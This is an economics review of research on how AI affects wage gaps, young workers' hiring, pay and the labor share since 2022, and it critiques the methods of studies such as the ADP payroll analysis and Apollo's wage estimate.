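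In a second version of their model, Hosseini and Lichtinger replace the strict requirements with the cost of retraining for each possible move. Lower barriers alone then reduce wage inequality between occupations by about 9 percent in the long run, and four-fifths of that reduction occurs within nine years. The 9 percent figure excludes the productivity gains that widened the gaps in the basic model.

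| | Does AI make tasks easier for people? | Who can change occupation? | Effect on pay gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt | Yes | Anyone, but missing skills lower productivity | 90–10 ratio falls by 13 to 33% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger, basic model | Yes | Only people who are fully qualified | Gaps between occupations widen |
| Freund and Mann | No | Anyone, with the skills they already have | Slight gains for the low-paid, large differences within occupations |
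| Fan | No | Mostly people in similar jobs | Exposed occupations fall behind others |

The strict requirement fits surgery, where a license is compulsory, while Althoff and Reichardt's gradual penalty is a better fit for marketing, since a beginner with a good tool can start work right away. Most occupations fall in between, so how much AI narrows pay gaps will depend partly on licensing rules and on whether employers insist on degrees.

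The effect on pay also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If AI makes lawyers more productive but people buy little more legal advice, the price falls and customers get most of the benefit. Althoff and Reichardt assume an elasticity of substitution of 1.57 between occupations, a measure of how readily buyers switch toward whatever gets cheaper. With the number of lawyers fixed, a 10 percent rise in their productivity then raises their relative pay by about 3.5 percent. At an elasticity of 3, their relative pay would rise by 6.6 percent, and large productivity gains in well-paid occupations would widen inequality more.

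Even if AI only helped people and never replaced them, higher productivity could come with wider or narrower pay gaps. In the models in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), productivity depends heavily on bottlenecks, which are tasks that too few people can do, while inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. Suppose a hospital has only two people who can read scans and 40 who can take blood samples. If AI lets three of the 40 read scans, patients get results much sooner, but the other 37 still compete for the same work. Agrawal and colleagues also find that AI widens wage gaps less when more people have the expertise to use it.

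AI may simplify tasks only for a while before it automates them. A paralegal who uses AI to do part of a lawyer's drafting gets better-paid work only while the drafting still needs a person. If AI later does it reliably by itself, both the paralegal and the lawyer lose that work. In Althoff and Reichardt's rapid scenario, inequality still falls further than in the slower ones, but in that scenario AI does only 37 percent of tasks by itself, and everyone whose occupation shrinks finds another job.

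## What has happened to jobs and pay since 2022?

Economists can now check some of these forecasts against almost four years of payroll records, surveys and job advertisements. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most studies of AI's effect on the labor market compare what happened before and after that month.

American employers have been slow to hire but have laid off few workers. The hiring rate dropped to 3.2 percent in July 2026, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, while new claims for unemployment benefits stayed historically low, at 206,000 in the last full week of August. Job seekers may therefore have to search for a long time, even though people who already have jobs are likely to keep them. Economists disagree about how much of the weak hiring is due to AI.

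### Employment as a whole

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou's exposure scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

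The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for AI's effect on jobs by tracking the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. The Lab found a broadly stable labor market in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, its researchers wrote in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Its update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had shifted, but not in a way clearly linked to AI's arrival.

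In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of people's pay and hours. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found no significant effect on either. It came out before the wide use of AI agents, which carry out many steps of a job by themselves.

### The gap among young workers

Changes in employment differed widely by age, which the averages don't show. In the ADP data, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

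About 57 percent of these young workers were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. For every 1,000 of them, the changes look like this:

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 570 | 507 | 89 |
| Less exposed occupations | 430 | 473 | 110 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 98 |

If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the less exposed ones, they would have employed 627 young people instead of 507, a difference of 120. But total employment of young people fell by only 20, because the less exposed occupations employed 43 more. Some of those 43 may have wanted an exposed job but taken a less exposed one instead. Each person who did so widens the gap twice, by lowering the index for exposed occupations and raising the index for less exposed ones. If 30 of them had found exposed jobs, the gap would be only about 9 percent. The 19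 percent figure therefore shows how far employment in the two groups of occupations has diverged, and greatly overstates how many young people are out of work.

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 percent. A general slump in fields such as software or customer service should have hurt these older workers too. The gap among the young has also kept growing, and on the same measure it was 15 percent in July 2025.

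Most of it comes from hiring. The rate at which workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and among the young it fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. If employers were replacing their junior staff with AI, the rate of leaving should have risen. Instead, the hiring rates of the two groups diverged after 2022. The losers are mostly people who weren't hired, so they don't appear in layoff counts. There may be exceptions, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

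AI's effect on employment also seems to depend on whether people use it to automate tasks or to help with them, judging by Anthropic's records of Claude use. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect was about 4 points for people in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. Where people commonly used Claude for help, employment of workers in their forties grew by about 2 points more, but there was no clear effect on the young.

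Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they learn on the job. For example, a language model can apply the same rules for depreciating a van that a new accounting graduate has learned, but an accountant with 20 years of practice also knows which clients tend to forget to report their vehicles. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The pattern for young people is no longer statistically significant when the economists account for how many graduates work in each occupation.

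### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap of about 18 percentage points in young workers' employment growth between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

The result weakens most when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The gap then shrinks from 18 points to 9. In a larger sample of firms with a shorter history, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of work graduates do, so removing the effect of education may also remove part of the effect of AI. The data can't fully separate the two, because graduates make up no more than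 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. However, among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones, such as office clerks, still did worse than the rest, which favors AI as a cause.

The pandemic also complicates the timing, because exposed occupations boomed when people who could work from home kept their jobs. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in these occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, compared with 2018 and 2019. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom, so the end of the boom doesn't easily explain the other 17.

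The speed of the decline supports the AI explanation less. The relative decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. It was 13 points between mid-2020 and late 2022, or a little over 5 points a year, and 17 points from then to June 2026, or a little under 5 a year. The recovery from the pandemic may have ended just as AI began to have an effect, or a single slow change may have been at work throughout.

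Interest rates are a popular alternative explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022 and expensive credit makes firms cautious about hiring. But the gap barely changes when the economists control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. The most sensitive occupations are in fields such as construction, where exposure to AI is low. However, the control relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures how rates affect the production of goods, so it may miss their effect on a software company that depends on investors' money.

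Remote work might also discourage firms from hiring beginners, who learn less when their colleagues are at home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The results may differ partly because Lambert and Schindler define "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by age.

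The gap is also much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau, allows a comparison for 2022 to 2024:

| Employment growth of young workers, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
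| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The overall national figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. The survey and ADP's data agree closely about private office work but disagree about schools, hospitals and government. Part of the disagreement arises because the Census Bureau changed how it estimated immigration for 2024, which affected the survey's totals. ADP's clients also tend to be large firms, so young people who found work at small ones would be missing from its data. The evidence that young people's job prospects are worsening is therefore much stronger for banks and consulting firms than for the economy as a whole.

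The headline estimate in earlier versions of the study compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm. It showed a relative decline of 13 percent, and later 16 percent. These within-firm estimates still show a decline, but they are sensitive to how the economists process the data. The current headline figure of 19 percent uses no controls.

Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, for example, used government records and found that early-career hiring in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes in its *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) that some of these trends may have started earlier.

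### Graduates looking for work

If employers hire fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates may rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because many graduates start looking for work then. Fairlie and Wu therefore compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it.

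Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without a degree. The official measure counts people as unemployed only if they have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu added those who said they wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it was still not significantly higher than in earlier summers.

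These results are compatible with the ADP data, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a junior analyst and works in a restaurant instead is not unemployed. In the table of 1,000 young workers, the exposed occupations lost 63 jobs, but total employment fell by only 20. Even if all 20 people were looking for work, the unemployment rate would have risen by just two percentage points in three and a half years.

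A survey could easily miss a change of that size. Suppose it reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and finds 8 percent unemployed. The difference between two summers then has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Even when unemployment does change, the cause is hard to identify. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that unemployment also responds to economic disruptions, natural disasters and the seasons.

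Fairlie and Wu rule out the sudden surge in graduate unemployment that some business leaders predicted for 2026. But an unemployment rate doesn't show whether the graduates who found work got jobs that use their degree, and most of the damage may be among those who didn't.

### Are 1.5 million office jobs missing?

A much larger figure comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies careers, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its path from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that actual employment was about 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that path. The researchers concluded that the missing workers were never hired, and warned that AI may not be the whole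 explanation.

The 31.9 million is a count of jobs, but the 33.4 million is a projection over roughly seven years, so small changes in the assumed growth rate have a large effect on the gap of about 1.5 million between them. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the projection assumes, the gap shrinks by about 230,000 jobs. If it would have grown 0.7 points a year more slowly, there is no gap. Growth could have slowed that much without AI, for example because more Americans are reaching retirement age.

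The report's firmer evidence is the actual fall in white-collar employment, which has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. An aging population can't easily explain why office jobs shrank while others grew. But the choice of starting month matters here as well. White-collar employment must have been about 32.6 million in April 2023, which was above the long-run trend if that trend rises by more than about 0.7 percent a year. In that case, some of the later fall would be a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. The fall also began only five months after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganized their work around AI.

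Comparing industries avoids relying on the trend line. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This fits the ADP data, but the effect is much smaller than "1.5 million missing jobs" suggests.

### What changed when agents arrived

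Until late 2025, most people used AI by asking it questions. Agents can run programs, search databases and edit files on their own, so they are closer to automating whole pieces of work. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agents' effect without having anyone rate tasks.

Borri and colleagues started with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI use. They counted a response as an agent's work if it ended with the model calling another program, such as a database. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. By that measure, agents' share of use rose from 8.5 percent in September 2025 to 76.8 percent a year later.

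Next, they checked how each company's share price moved in weeks when the use of agents grew unusually fast, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. A company's exposure is the strength of this relationship over 26 weeks, and it is high if the company's shares tend to rise in such weeks. Shares in health companies, by contrast, tended to fall by about 0.5 percent in a week when growth in agent use was one standard deviation higher.

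The measure therefore captures investors' expectations, which can be wrong. It does have some connection to what companies do, since those with higher scores were more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months. A share price could rise because investors expect the company to save on staff or to sell more. If higher sales were the main reason, however, the company should be hiring more people.

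Instead, growth in job postings was lower at the exposed companies. Borri and colleagues matched the scores to 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 companies. A company whose exposure was one standard deviation above average had 2.1 percent lower growth in postings over the following six months and 3.2 percent lower over nine. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once they accounted for agents.

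They also used the release of Claude Code 2.0, an agent for programming, on September 29, 2025 as a natural experiment. Companies with high and low exposure had similar trends in postings before the release. Afterward, one standard deviation of exposure went with 4.7 percent lower growth over six months, or 4.2 percent after allowing for exposure to AI in general. For an average company in the sample, the lower figure means 82 fewer advertisements out of about 2,000. The decline was concentrated in jobs below the senior level:

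| Kind of job advertised | Difference in growth over six months |
|---|---|
| Senior positions | −0.4% (not significant) |
| All other positions | −4.5% |
| At least six years' experience required | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Five years' experience or less required | −4.9% |

The decline in postings extended beyond junior positions. In estimates without the control for general AI exposure, postings fell by 3.5 percent for junior positions and 4.6 percent for all others, a difference that was not significant. Agents do not seem to have hurt senior staff, but mid-career workers fared no better than beginners. The ADP data, by contrast, show little effect on anyone over 30. The results may differ because employers don't need to advertise jobs that are already filled, so weak demand for mid-career staff would reduce postings before it reduced employment.

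Exposure explains only a small part of why some companies' postings grew faster than others', and something else may have affected the same companies in autumn 2025. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring because companies sometimes advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. Still, the study's before-and-after comparison is clearer than in studies that start with ChatGPT's release, because by autumn 2025 the pandemic boom was long over and interest rates had stopped rising.

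### Why the job studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which workers the researchers studied. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. If 63 out of every 1,000 of them lost or never got an exposed job, that is at most 0.6 percent of total employment, spread over three and a half years. Yale's figures cover workers of all ages, so an effect this small would hardly show up in them even if AI had caused all of it.

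Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations and Borri and colleagues compare companies, so neither can detect an effect that is the same everywhere. If AI led every company to advertise 5 percent fewer jobs, Borri and colleagues would find no difference between companies. They would also miss a productivity effect that raised hiring across the economy. A 19 percent gap between two groups of young workers therefore can't be converted into a number of jobs that AI has destroyed.

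Exposure scores also make the evidence harder to interpret. Borri and colleagues tested Eloundou's, Webb's and Anthropic's scores and found that all three do little to predict which companies cut back on advertising. Companies with the same mix of occupations can use AI very differently, so studies that rely only on occupations tend to hide its effect.

No single alternative to AI explains the whole pattern well. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom explain the weak hiring of 2023 well, and probably account for much of the fall in office jobs that began then. They don't explain as well why the gap among young workers was still widening in 2026, or why companies exposed to AI agents pulled back when they did. AI has probably reduced hiring for some junior office jobs, but nobody has a good measure of how much.

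### Has pay fallen behind?

AI could also lower pay without reducing employment. In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, for young or older workers. But average pay can rise when a company stops hiring beginners, because the remaining workers are better paid, so the researchers also looked at people who stayed with the same employer. Those workers' real pay grew somewhat more slowly in more exposed jobs, at all ages, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. Among young people starting a new job, pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

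Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which make up much of the income in some exposed occupations. If a bank halved its analysts' bonuses, the base pay data would not change. Borri and colleagues also find no decline in advertised wages.

By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at Apollo Global Management, estimated in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* that real wages in highly exposed occupations grew 6.7 percent less than in others after ChatGPT's release. They found no detectable effect on employment. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The losses were largest among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7 percent, and not significant among the highest-paid. Apollo, an investment company, has a financial interest in how AI affects the businesses it invests in, so its estimate deserves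 extra scrutiny.

Edlich and Slok counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's observed exposure measure. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) reported that only 11 of their 321 occupations did. Chance setbacks in two or three of them could move the average, and dividing the 11 into four pay groups leaves an average of fewer than three per group. The employment estimate is also too imprecise to show that AI left employment unchanged, since its margin of error runs from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 11 percent.

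Edlich and Slok's equation compares the average level of real wages in 2023–2025 with the average in 2015–2022, for exposed occupations relative to the rest. The 6.7 percent figure is therefore a difference between the two periods, not a yearly slowdown. If pay in exposed occupations had been slipping since 2018, that decline would also count toward it.

The wage data make it harder still to blame AI. They come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, a government survey of employers that combines several years of answers to get reliable figures for small occupations. For its May 2015 estimates, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used six rounds of the survey going back to November 2012 and updated the older answers with an index of wage growth. On the same schedule, the May 2023 figures would include only one round conducted after ChatGPT's release, the May 2024 figures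 three, and the May 2025 figures five. Half of the answers in Apollo's "after" period would therefore predate ChatGPT's release.

An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that this method limits the use of the data for studying changes over time. The California Employment Development Department's *OEWS Wages* gives similar advice, and adds that changes in the survey and in how occupations are classified also affect comparisons between years.

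Pooling the rounds would normally make a real effect of AI look smaller and later than it was, but it also carries the upheaval of 2021 and 2022 into the years after ChatGPT. During that upheaval, restaurants and warehouses were short of staff, and many raised wages quickly. This could have made low-paid office jobs fall behind other low-paid jobs even without AI, and the gap would then be biggest at the bottom of the pay scale, where Edlich and Slok found it. They acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their results. Their data can show that pay in a few exposed occupations has fallen behind, but not that this began in 2023 or that AI caused it.

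The slower raises among ADP's long-serving employees are better evidence, because they are measured for the same people from month to month. We would also expect slower raises to be the first sign that AI is weakening workers' bargaining position. Employers seldom cut anyone's pay outright, but they can give smaller raises and let inflation reduce what the pay is worth. If an exposed worker's raise is one percentage point smaller each year, the difference is easy to overlook after three years, but after ten it is nearly a tenth of their pay.

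## How much income moves from labor to capital?

When pay grows more slowly than output year after year, workers' share of national income falls. The US labor share has reached a record low, but how low depends on the definition:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 51.0% (first quarter of 2026) | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) |
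| Labor share of nonfarm business output | 63.9% (first quarter of 2000) | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Figures cited by Autor and Kausik | 67.8% (1987) | 58.4% (2019) |

The measure in the first row covers the whole economy but leaves out what the self-employed earn. The figure for early 2026 comes from Daily Tidings' *Oregon Paychecks Fall Behind*, and the latest one from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). According to Main Street Independent, workers are likely to receive less than half of US income in 2026 as a whole, for the first time since at least 1929. The first three quarters average 50.3 percent, including 50.4 percent in the second, so the fourth would have to be below 49.0 percent for that to happen, unless the government has revised the earlier figures down.

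The series in the second row goes back to 1947. It divides workers' compensation by the value that nonfarm businesses add (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). It includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their own labor. The latest figure is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, took the figure for 2000 from a 2017 publication. Later revisions may have changed that figure, so the fall of 11 points is approximate.

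Total wages and salaries rose by 0.9 percent before inflation between the first and second quarters of 2026, from an annual rate of $13.27 trillion to $13.39 trillion. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 percent over the same period. Profits swing much more than wages do, so a few quarters are weak evidence of the long-run trend.

The third row shows that the decline started long before ChatGPT. Autor and Kausik attribute these figures to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but their own calculations use an international dataset, the Penn World Table. In that dataset, the US labor share fell an average of 0.1 percent a year between 1954 and 2019, compared with almost 0.5 percent a year in the figures they cite for 1987 to 2019.

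### Why the share fell before AI

One explanation for the fall in labor's share of income is automation. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that the labor share had declined in most countries and industries. According to *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025), they attributed about half of the fall since the 1980s to information technology, which made investment goods cheaper. Other economists blame dominant firms, which can charge prices well above their costs and often need few workers for each dollar of sales. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalization among the causes.

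Housing can also lower the labor share. Rent is capital income, and national statistics include the rent that homeowners would pay if they didn't own their homes. If housing becomes more expensive, a larger part of national income goes to property owners, even without automation. Jakob Madsen and colleagues found a related effect for buildings in general. Because firms can't easily replace offices and factories with more workers, they spend a larger share of their income on buildings when buildings get more expensive.

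Several causes can produce the same fall in the labor share, so economists have to look at what else changed. A hypothetical firm might spend 60 percent of its income on labor and 30 percent on capital, and keep 10 percent as profit. The 30 percent includes the normal return that investors require.

| Share of the firm's income | Before | It automates | It raises prices by 20% | It cuts pay by a sixth |
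|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of capital | 30% | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Profit above that cost | 10% | 10% | 25% | 20% |

The labor share falls by ten points in all three cases, but the share spent on capital rises only if the firm automates. Simcha Barkai found in 2020 that the shares of both labor and capital fell in the United States while profits grew, which points to higher markups. However, company accounts don't separate the normal return on capital from the profit above it. If the firm in the example owns capital worth three times its yearly income, a normal return of 10 percent a year equals 30 percent of income. At 13 percent, it equals 39 percent, and nearly all of the extra profit disappears. Economists who disagree about the normal return can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same accounts.

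Comparing firms and industries also helps identify why the labor share fell. Suppose one firm has a labor share of 70 percent, another has 40 percent, and each makes half of all sales. Their combined labor share is 55 percent. If the second firm grows to three-quarters of sales, the combined share drops to 47.5 percent, although neither firm has automated anything. If cheap imports were the main cause, the labor share should have fallen most in industries that compete with foreign producers, such as furniture, and hardly at all in barbershops. If weaker unions were the cause, it should have fallen most where unions lost members, even in workplaces that bought no new machines.

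The Bureau's series shows a fall of about 11 points since 2000, even though it leaves out the rental value of owner-occupied homes. A rise in that value therefore can't be the main reason for the fall.

These causes also affect each other. A union has less bargaining power if the employer can buy software that does its members' work, and a company that develops better AI than its rivals may become dominant. In both cases, automation would appear in the data as higher profits rather than as more spending on capital.

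### When more AI lowers the labor share but raises wages

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, derives the condition under which AI reduces workers' share of income but still raises their pay. Firms in the model combine labor (L), AI capital (M) and other capital such as buildings (K):

Y = K^α × [L^ρ + (φM)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ)

Y is output, φ is the productivity of AI, and α is other capital's share of income. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. The higher σ is, the more easily AI can replace people.

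If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the ratio of AI income to labor income is (φM/L)^ρ. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, ρ is 0.5, so 10 percent more AI raises this ratio by about 5 percent. If AI initially receives 20 percent of the combined income of labor and AI, the ratio rises from 0.25 to about 0.2625, and labor's share falls from 80 to about 79.2 percent, a relative decline of 1 percent.

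If s is AI's part of that combined income, and the amounts of labor and other capital stay the same, 1 percent more AI has these effects, in percent:

change in labor share = −ρ × s

change in output = (1 − α) × s

change in wage = (1 − α − ρ) × s

The third line is the sum of the first two, because the wage equals the labor share times output per worker. The labor share falls if ρ is above 0, which means an elasticity above 1. The wage rises if ρ is below 1 − α, which means an elasticity below 1/α. If α is one-third, AI therefore lowers the labor share and raises wages when the elasticity is between 1 and 3. The table shows what 10 percent more AI would do when s is 0.2:

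| Elasticity between labor and AI | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.3% | +2.0% | +3.3% |
| 1 | +1.3% | 0 | +1.3% |
| 2 | +1.3% | −1.0% | +0.3% |
| 3 | +1.3% | −1.3% | 0 |
| 5 | +1.3% | −1.6% | −0.3% |

These are percentages of the starting values, not percentage points. At an elasticity of 2, for example, the labor share falls from 53.3 to 52.8 percent.

Yango uses an elasticity of 2 and considers this cautious, because most estimates for labor and capital in general lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and even the high estimates reach only about 1.3. If AI resembles earlier kinds of capital, wages should be safe. At an elasticity below 1, AI would raise the labor share, so most of these estimates contradict Yango's view that AI will probably lower it. However, they are a poor guide to AI because they mostly describe equipment that needs an operator, such as a truck, whereas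 an AI agent can write a report without an analyst.

The upper limit of 3 applies only while the amount of other capital is fixed. If investors supply as many buildings and machines as firms want at a constant return, more AI can't lower the wage in this model, whatever the elasticity. Caselli and Manning's result for the average wage relies on the same assumption about the supply of capital.

The condition also applies only when firms get more of the AI they already have. When AI becomes able to do new tasks, the labor share can fall even at a low elasticity. In the simple task model, each task takes a fixed share of spending, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1, yet the labor share falls each time a machine takes over another task.

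### Would a smaller share pay workers more?

Autor and Kausik argue that wages in rich countries would be higher if labor's share of income were lower. Their theorem assumes competition and constant returns to scale. Output per worker then depends on capital per worker (k) and on the technology in use, which they describe by the labor share it produces (λ). The wage is λ times output per worker, so for a given k it depends only on λ. The labor share that maximizes the wage therefore depends only on k.

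At a labor share of zero, workers earn nothing. At 100 percent they receive all the output, but there may be little of it because capital contributes nothing to production. The highest wage can therefore lie somewhere in between. When the elasticity between labor and capital is 1, the formula is simple:

ln(wage) = ln(A) + ln(λ) + (1 − λ) × ln(k)

A is productivity. Raising λ increases the second term because workers get a larger share of output, but it shrinks the third because production relies less on capital. The two effects balance when λ = 1/ln(k), so the labor share that maximizes the wage falls as capital per worker rises.

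Autor and Kausik applied a more general version of this formula to the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and nine countries in the European Union. They estimate that a lower labor share would raise the average wage in all twelve, with the smallest effect in Italy and the largest in Denmark. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share, for example from 60 to 59.4 percent, would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. They attribute about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. In the other countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

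A serious weakness of these estimates is that they depend on the units used to measure capital. Suppose there is $200 of capital for every hour of work. The natural logarithm of 200 is 5.3, so the simple formula puts the wage-maximizing labor share at 1/5.3, or 19 percent. Counting the same capital in hundreds of dollars makes k equal to 2 and its logarithm 0.69, so the formula gives 144 percent. Since the labor share can't exceed 100 percent, the second result implies that any fall in it would lower wages, even though the economy is the same in both cases.

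The problem arises because Autor and Kausik assume that productivity, A, stays the same when the labor share changes. Changing the unit also changes A, by an amount that depends on the labor share, so holding A constant is a different assumption in each unit. Their more general formula has the same problem. The theorem is still correct, but the estimates are weak evidence that the labor share is too high in any of the twelve countries.

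Autor and Kausik acknowledge other limits to their argument. If the labor share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too, so the argument applies to the automating firm in the earlier example but not to the one that raises its prices. Workers in some sectors can also lose even when the average wage rises. Finally, the growing income from capital goes to its owners, and ownership is very unequal.

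### Evidence from AI patents

The most direct evidence on AI and the labor share comes from Europe. Minniti and colleagues compared 273 regions between 2000 and 2017, using patent applications to measure how much AI each region developed. They controlled for investment, research spending, output per worker and other characteristics. When a region's AI patents per worker doubled, its labor share fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percent. (The elasticities behind these figures, about −0.005 to −0.016, imply a slightly smaller fall of 0.35 to 1.1 percent.)

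*AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, a summary for general readers by Minniti, Prettner and colleagues, gives the same numbers in percentage points, which would make the effect almost twice as large. The journal article gives them in percent. It estimates that AI lowered the labor share by a total of 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52 percent.

AI was unusual in lowering the labor share. Regions with more patents in other digital technologies, or in all fields combined, tended to have higher labor shares, perhaps because workers received part of the profit from new inventions. The AI result is therefore less likely to reflect only a general effect of innovation.

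Workers with a medium or high level of education lost the most, mainly through lower pay. In a later study, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI reduced the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7 percent, through both pay and employment. The earlier study found no link between AI patents and high-skilled workers' share of employment, so the two studies differ on whether employment contributed to the losses.

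Patents are a better measure of who develops AI than of who uses it. If a company in Munich patents a program that replaces clerks in Madrid, the profits appear in Munich and the lost wages in Madrid. The study would find a lower labor share in Munich even if nobody there had lost work. The data also contain no patents on generative AI, so they can't show what language models have done since 2022.

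### Does AI complement skilled workers?

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland estimate how easily AI can replace other inputs in the US economy as a whole. In their model, skilled workers use equipment, and firms combine the two with AI. The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI and this combination is 0.89. Because it is below 1, more AI makes skilled workers with equipment more valuable to firms.

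If the price of AI halves in the model, firms use 89 percent more of it and output rises by 1 percent. The earnings gap between college graduates and other workers grows from 82 to 85 percent. Total spending on AI falls by about 5 percent, because firms buy less than twice as much at half the price. On this estimate, cheaper AI would not shift income toward the owners of AI.

But the elasticity mostly describes ordinary computers. Luduvice and Pinheiro had too few years of data on AI chips, so they used the stock of computers and related equipment. Computers make graduates more productive, but that doesn't show whether a firm with a capable AI agent would still need the graduates.

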